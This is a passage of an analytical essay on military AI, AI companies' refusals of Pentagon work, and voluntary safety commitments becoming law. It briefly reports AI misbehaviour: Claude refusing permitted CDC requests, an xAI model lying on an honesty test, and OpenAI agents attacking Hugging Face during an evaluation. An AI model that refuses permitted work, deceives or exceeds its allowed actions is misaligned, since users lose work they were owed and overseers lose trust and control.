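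Taken literally, Bessent's version would cover far more than nuclear weapons. But without an agreed text, each government can decide what being "involved" means. It might mean approving each target, approving a list of hundreds, or only switching on a drone. In the same month, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting rules that would have had to settle such questions. The statements may still help if the two governments ever negotiate, since both have now publicly endorsed human control.

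### The four questions applied to autonomous weapons

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, since 2012 | Yes, of any specific ban | Able, and increasingly tempted | It required senior approval but ruled out no type of weapon | Largely, through commanders' wish for weapons they can rely on |
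| Russia and Ukraine, since 2022 | Yes, of any specific ban | Strongly tempted by jamming, but only partly able | Apparently not | Largely, since immature technology explains the limited use |
| Israel, AI-assisted targeting in Gaza | Yes, of any rule specifically on AI | Yes | No, on the officers' account | No restraint to explain |

The general laws of war applied in all three cases, but they left armies free to automate the choice of targets if the results were lawful. No army is known to have had a reliable autonomous weapon, needed it badly and refused to use it on moral grounds. The technology has been good enough to tempt commanders for only a few years, so any norm against it has been tested for less time than the norms against gas or nuclear weapons. But so far, militaries have moved towards greater autonomy as it became useful.

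Among states' policies, the American one comes closest to restraint. The Pentagon adopted it before any treaty talks, and public unease probably encouraged officials to write it down. But commanders have their own reasons to distrust a weapon that might attack the wrong people, including their own troops. The evidence for conscience would be stronger if reviewers had rejected an effective weapon because a machine should not make the decision to attack, but the Pentagon has not announced such a case. Some of the clearest refusals have come from companies and their employees.

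It would also be hard to catch a government that broke its word. The officers who investigated the gas mine at Jaslo in 1939 could identify mustard gas, and seismic stations can detect a sizeable nuclear test. But investigators who recover a wrecked drone may find a camera and a chip capable of choosing targets without being able to prove that the drone chose its last target, because the same drone can attack with or without a person's approval, depending on a setting its owner can change.

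## AI companies and the military, 2018 to 2026

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that also sell to the public, so engineers and executives can refuse military work that no law forbids. Several have done so since 2018. The Pentagon has usually found another supplier, and in 2026 it also barred one company from military contracts after a refusal.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Google took a contract that year without announcing it, and most employees learned of it in early 2018. The company said the software only flagged images for people to review and was for "non-offensive" purposes. Critics inside Google replied that analysts could use the same images to decide whom to bomb.

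In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." They asked him to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Pichai published principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

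Google gave up little money at first. It valued the contract at $9 million, in a year when its parent company took in more than $100 billion, although according to internal emails the work might grow to $250 million a year. In October 2018 it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But Google also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

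Project Maven continued without Google. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, took over much of the work, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In 2024 Palantir won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million, and an American official said that the software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. The Google employees who protested had correctly predicted this kind of use, but their protest did not prevent it.

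### How the pledges disappeared

Until January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "military and warfare" uses of its models. That month it deleted those words but kept a rule against using its models to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to allow work such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with the Pentagon's research agency. By December it was working with Anduril, an American arms maker, on defences against drones.

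Meta let anyone download its Llama models under a licence that prohibited military use. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military intelligence. Meta could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Within days of the report, it said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama.

In February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, but it no longer ruled out any type of product.

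Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. The company had written it alone and could delete it without anyone's permission. During those years, military demand for AI grew and employees lost some of their influence. In 2018 an employee protest had made Google give up a contract, but in April 2024 the company fired about fifty workers over much smaller protests in its offices against a cloud contract with Israel.

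### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, did not object to military work in general. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that Claude was the first frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) on the government's classified networks. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

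Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had accepted the limits for about two years. In that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

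That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. For example, an agency might lawfully obtain scattered records of people's movements, purchases and online posts. Analysts could never study all of these records by hand, but an AI model might combine them into a profile of almost everyone, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent that.

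The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The immediate dispute was therefore over who had the right to decide. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said other suppliers had never raised them.

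Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created mainly to counter sabotage and espionage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252, a 2010 law covering the Pentagon's sensitive information systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

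Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press. He based the claim about approving operations on a December meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic said officials could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits.

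Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they remained in place.

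### What rival companies accepted

OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). OpenAI published parts of the contract, which allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. The contract prohibited using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said its models would run only on cloud servers, with its own safety software and staff involved.

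These terms sound similar to Anthropic's, but the weapons clause adds little to the Pentagon's own directive, which lets weapons attack without a person's approval and which the Pentagon can rewrite. The surveillance clause goes further, but its effect depends largely on what officials count as intentional. In a memo to his employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won the work, but the weapons clause is weak.

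Elon Musk's company xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. Google reportedly accepted similar terms in April, eight years after its employees' letter. In June a presidential memo went beyond individual contracts. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memo required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on.

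### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic had to bring two cases because Congress requires challenges under the 2018 law to go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to the section 3252 designation and the wider bans went to Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco. Lin temporarily blocked the designation and the bans in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

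She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had worked under the two limits for two years, and its officials did not suggest that Anthropic was a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. Trump and Hegseth then attacked the company's ideology, and Michael wrote in his memo that its behaviour in the press had increased the risk. Yet on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

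The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause quietly, but Lin did not think it had shown this. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that, if so, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have removed the supposed risk.

Lin also held that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns sabotage, malicious tampering and other subversion of a system by an "adversary". She read this as covering secret attacks, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps, such as seriously considering milder measures. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic and choose another supplier.

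### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court in Washington had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against courts managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

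On 25 September the court upheld that designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that this definition did not require a bad motive. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. But Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, and that Anthropic's training shapes how each version behaves.

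Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing important operations to fail. This worry is reasonable, because in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem, and a similar refusal during a battle could be deadly.

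However, changing the contract might not make such failures less likely. Claude might refuse an order because of its training even if Anthropic had signed the Pentagon's clause, and a model from a company that accepted every lawful use might do the same. The Pentagon and its contractors test each version before using it, which is a more direct way to find such problems. Katsas thought the Pentagon could end all use of Claude instead of examining every possible use by every contractor.

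Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deliberate deception because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage" in the law's list of threats. She believed Congress had not meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to obey the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

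### Why the two courts disagreed

The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the laws. Section 3252 requires an adversary, while the 2018 law does not. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition.

The courts' views on free speech are harder to reconcile because both designations grew out of the same dispute. The appeals court agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's statements about AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Hegseth's ultimatum supports this finding, since he threatened the designation specifically if Anthropic rejected the clause. But wanting a more reliable supplier does not explain why he forbade military contractors to do even unrelated business with Anthropic, an order the government later conceded no law allowed. Lin's explanation fits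 the whole episode better, although the designation under the 2018 law is easier to defend than the wider ban.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until a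 court rules otherwise.

### Whether a refusal changes more than the supplier

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly. According to Constantin, its chief technology officer said in September 2026 that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other companies' models, and that he expected to move the rest by the end of the month. Project Maven had also continued after Google left.

One company's refusal can prevent a military use of AI only if every other capable supplier also refuses. Suppose five companies could do a job, and each has an 80% chance of turning it down, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the Pentagon would still find a willing supplier about two times out of three. In practice, the companies' decisions affect one another. One company's refusal might encourage engineers elsewhere to object, but it also leaves more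 money for whoever accepts.

Defenders of refusal can point to smaller effects. After the Maven protests, a Pentagon advisory board drafted ethical principles for military AI, which the department adopted in 2020. OpenAI strengthened its surveillance clause when people compared its contract with Anthropic's demands. Claude topped Apple's American download chart the weekend after the ban, so some consumers evidently approved of the refusal. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, although their companies were competing for the same work.

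Protests and refusals have had modest effects. They delayed work, drew public attention to it and improved some contracts, but the Pentagon is not known to have given up any use of AI because of them. The Pentagon denied planning the two uses that Anthropic prohibited, so it is impossible to tell whether Anthropic's refusal prevented anything. The punishment may make other companies less willing to refuse. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

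### Who should set the limits

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons would still object to letting a company decide how a democracy fights. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a weapon, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. AFPI, a policy institute allied with Trump, supported the government in the appeals court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but said it cannot become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

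This objection is strongest when an army already depends on the product. If officials had to call Anthropic for an exception during an attack, a few executives could decide the outcome of an operation they knew little about. According to a Lawfare analysis that found serious legal problems with the government's actions, Claude also raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues". A company with different politics could use the same power to obstruct a policy that most voters support.

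The objection is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because the government can then buy from someone else. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. Governments also have no general right to make people work on weapons those people consider wrong. Hegseth's demand that companies allow all lawful uses would leave the limits to elected representatives only if they had written some into law. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Geneva talks have not produced a treaty, so in practice the Pentagon sets most of the limits on them.

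Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting or expressly allowing the two uses. Elected representatives would then make the decision, and Hegseth and Amodei would not have to trust each other. A European company might face the same problem, because the European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. It would have to rely on its contract, as Anthropic did.

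### The four questions applied to AI companies

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Able, but only modestly tempted | It completed the contract and declined to renew it | In part, through fear of losing engineers |
| Google's pledge against weapons, 2018–25 | Yes | Able, and increasingly tempted | For almost seven years, then it dropped the pledge | In part, through low demand in the early years |
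| Anthropic and autonomous weapons, 2025–26 | Yes, of any specific ban | Strongly tempted, but doubtful that Claude was able | Yes, despite the designation | Largely, through the technology's unreliability |
| Anthropic and mass surveillance of Americans, 2025–26 | Yes, for surveillance that the law allows | Yes | Yes, despite the designation | In part, through its reputation for safety |

Google's fear of losing engineers counts as an effect of the norm, as it did for the invented voice-software company, because the engineers objected on moral grounds. But their objection succeeded against a small contract that Google could easily do without.

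Anthropic faced much greater pressure and still refused. It had commercial reasons to refuse, since it presents itself as safety-minded and many of its employees and customers value that. But it could hardly have expected extra sales to make up for several billion dollars in lost revenue.

Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance is better evidence of conscience than its objection to autonomous warfare. The company said that Claude was not yet good enough for autonomous warfare, so that objection could disappear as its models improve. Its main worry about mass surveillance was that AI would make surveillance too effective, and better models would increase that worry.

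## AI companies' safety promises and their partial conversion into law, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's limits on military use were terms it set for its customers. Since 2023, AI companies have also promised the public that they will test, protect and release their most capable models carefully. Governments asked for many of these promises when they had no laws ready, and some governments have since made it illegal for a company to break its own published rules.

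### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The companies would test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, and share what they learned about risks. They would protect their models' weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy a model. They would reward outsiders who found flaws, help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, and report each major new model's abilities and limits. They would also study harms such as bias and build AI to help with problems such as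 cancer and climate change.

The companies had reasons to do much of this anyway. A firm that has spent heavily on a model wants to protect it from theft, and the document describes red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful than anything then on the market. The document included no deadlines and no arrangements for checking compliance. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until such rules arrived.

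Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the large American developers, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Each company also promised to say what level of risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below that level.

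Unlike most weapons norms, this promise covered development as well as use. But the companies would set their own thresholds, consulting governments "as appropriate", and could keep commercially sensitive details from the public. An earlier promise also gave reason for doubt. At the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report that three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access by late April 2024.

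METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped to invent such frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, are not on the list. Only eight of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting development, although every signatory was expected to make such a promise under the Seoul text.

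### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had made public by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

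The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and none satisfied all three indicators. They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%, although such a scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

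Some high scores mean little. The average for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such products passed automatically. All sixteen companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Vague promises were also hard to score. Meta, for example, received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect.

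A company scored zero if it published no adequate evidence, even if it was keeping the promise in private. Wang and colleagues justify this by noting that the companies made their promises publicly and say they favour transparency. The rule also let each company control its own score by deciding what to disclose. But only one of the eight commitments, on reporting about models, required publication, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret from thieves. The 17% therefore measures what companies disclosed about protecting their weights, and their actual security could have been much better.

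The study also cannot show whether the promises changed companies' behaviour, because it had no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison group of similar companies that had not signed, such as King and Lenox had for Responsible Care. Its automated search even included actions from the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that without a promise.

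### Promises on release day

A safety promise is hardest for a company to keep when a model is ready to sell but the promised work is unfinished. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several such cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework that consisted largely of placeholders. It published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. This version set an unusually clear rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when it acts on a computer by itself, as coding models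 often do. The next model in the dispute, Grok 4.1 Thinking, satisfied the rule with a rate of 49%, though that is hardly safer than 51%.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. Its framework, as METR quotes it, requires High-rated models to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk" before deployment. Critics said these had to include safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet that standard. The company said the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher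 Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous. OpenAI did not need an independent body to settle the question before releasing the model.

That same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. The new version scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new risk evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later said that Google had also run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this newer model, which is reasonable but unproven. If Google did run additional tests, it may have kept its promise, but the spokesperson's statement was the only evidence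 outsiders had.

In all three cases, the company released the model and defended its interpretation of the rules. None said openly that it was making an exception. A promise may have some force if companies are reluctant to admit breaking it, but these promises gave users little protection because each company judged its own compliance.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy matched safeguards to levels of capability and implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if the safeguards were not ready. On 24 February 2026 the company released a third version without the promise to pause. The company was in a dispute with the Pentagon at the time, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the change, had been pushing for it for about a year.

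Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a post giving his own views, he writes that getting a company to pause alone was never a main goal. He had hoped fear of embarrassment would make companies finish safety work on time, and that governments would later turn common practices into regulation. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself more firmly.

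Karnofsky's first argument is about security. By his account, people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed hackers once Anthropic's models could dramatically speed up AI research or substantially help a state's weapons programme. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching that point within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not build such defences in time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting its products so severely that the effect would be similar. He expected some competitors close behind to treat the pause as an opportunity.

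He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a model is safe, but nobody can show that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it strengthened its safeguards because it could not make a good enough case that Claude posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial and other efforts, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped work on the basis of such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm.

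Karnofsky's third argument is that removing the threat of a halt makes it easier to report a danger truthfully. The people who judged whether a model had crossed a threshold knew that a positive answer could halt the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. But removing the threat also removes the main action that a report of danger was supposed to trigger.

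The new policy requires a public risk report every three to six months. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. The policy adds a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments. Anthropic also promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar. Existing protections stay in place, but the stronger security against states is now only a recommendation for the whole industry.

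Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's decision to weaken its commitment to pause, but came to see more merit in it. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy had let it relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent ones. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain a promise it would not honour. However, a real pause might have persuaded governments to act, and they do not expect the same effect from a report that admits serious risk while justifying a release. They also worry that competitors will copy the weaker promise without the additional reporting. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more critical. He treated the change as a question of trust because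 Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky makes a good case that one company's pause might achieve little. But he writes that he does not believe any frontier company will significantly slow down on its own because of such a policy. If he is right, any company's Seoul promise to stop in extreme cases never offered much protection. The Seoul text does allow signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, as Anthropic did.

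### The research threshold of November 2026

Less than nine months later, on 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, one of those that had worried Karnofsky. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, to meet this threshold Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as it would otherwise see in two. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, and continuing the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further.

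Anthropic said it had relied on what it expected from future models rather than on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written in the safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. Using a forecast makes sense because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished. But it also makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, since Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

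The policy then called for precautions. Anthropic planned to record all critical AI development and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also planned to do ambitious security research, systematically test whether its models were pursuing unintended aims, and improve its internal searches for ways around its safeguards. It would report its progress and let outsiders review the reports. None of this required the company to slow down. Zinner notes that the policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but that Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone.

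According to Williams and Freund, the February policy measured acceleration in much the same way as the old policy's higher research threshold, by whether AI could compress two years of progress into one. Karnofsky's account lists reaching that threshold as one of the points at which the old policy would have required Anthropic to have defences against state hackers or pause. The old policy might not have stopped the company in November, because Anthropic could have used the exception in the footnote or argued that a forecast did not count. But it would have had to defend that choice in public, which the February revision had already made unnecessary.

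Outsiders had more opportunity to question Anthropic than they had to question any company under the White House commitments. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version.

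These reviews still depended on Anthropic's permission. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it removed nothing. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. That reason is credible, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question.

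### When a broken promise becomes illegal

California was the first American state to give safety frameworks legal force. Its SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, as quoted by METR. The state does not set the thresholds, but a company that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex about a month after the law took effect. If OpenAI relied on the disputed framework to comply, a court could eventually decide what the text required.

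New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, also requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models have a broader duty to assess and reduce serious risks. A code of practice describes how they can do so. Companies may refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the Act's duties still apply to them. Signatories must meet some minimum requirements, such as defining measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

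The penalties differ greatly in size. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026. A company with $20 billion in revenue takes in $1 million in less than half an hour. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company of that size.

Older laws against false statements may cover promises that these newer laws miss. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the states can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission has long used this authority against companies that broke promises they had chosen to make in their privacy policies. In principle, it could treat a false claim about safety testing the same way. It would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them, which is easier for a statement such as "we tested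 this model" than for a goal such as "we will strive to reduce risk". SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them.

Consumer law punishes deception, so it offers little protection against a company that changes its policy openly. Anthropic announced the end of its pause promise and explained it at length, so a claim of deception about future models would be hard to sustain. Investors have further protection because a company that sells shares can be liable for misleading them about important facts. This may help explain why Anthropic disclosed the November threshold in a securities filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

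California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* that the case concerned a break-in that July, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. A court could find a company at fault for such harm even if it had made no promises, so a victory for California would not necessarily make voluntary promises easier to enforce. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations are unproved.

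### Does the law reward thin frameworks?

A law that holds companies to their own written safety promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose a developer promises ten specific tests before each release, releases four models a year, and has a 5% chance of missing any given test. On average, it will miss two tests a year and risk $2 million in fines. A competitor that promises only "appropriate testing" can skip the same tests, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation. The fines are small, but bad publicity and legal costs would also discourage specific promises.

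Anthropic's conduct fits this prediction. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. An auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal document would probably find that it complied, so the audit would have the same weakness as Responsible Care's.

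The policy analyst Dean Ball defends the law's flexibility, arguing that AI changes too quickly for legislators to write good technical standards, so engineers should take the lead. Karnofsky's experience partly supports this argument. He now thinks Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights may have led it to neglect more ordinary security, and a statute that set the same priority in 2023 would have been slow to correct. Karnofsky also observes that legislators are much more willing to require what companies already do. SB 53 might never have passed if companies had not published frameworks first.

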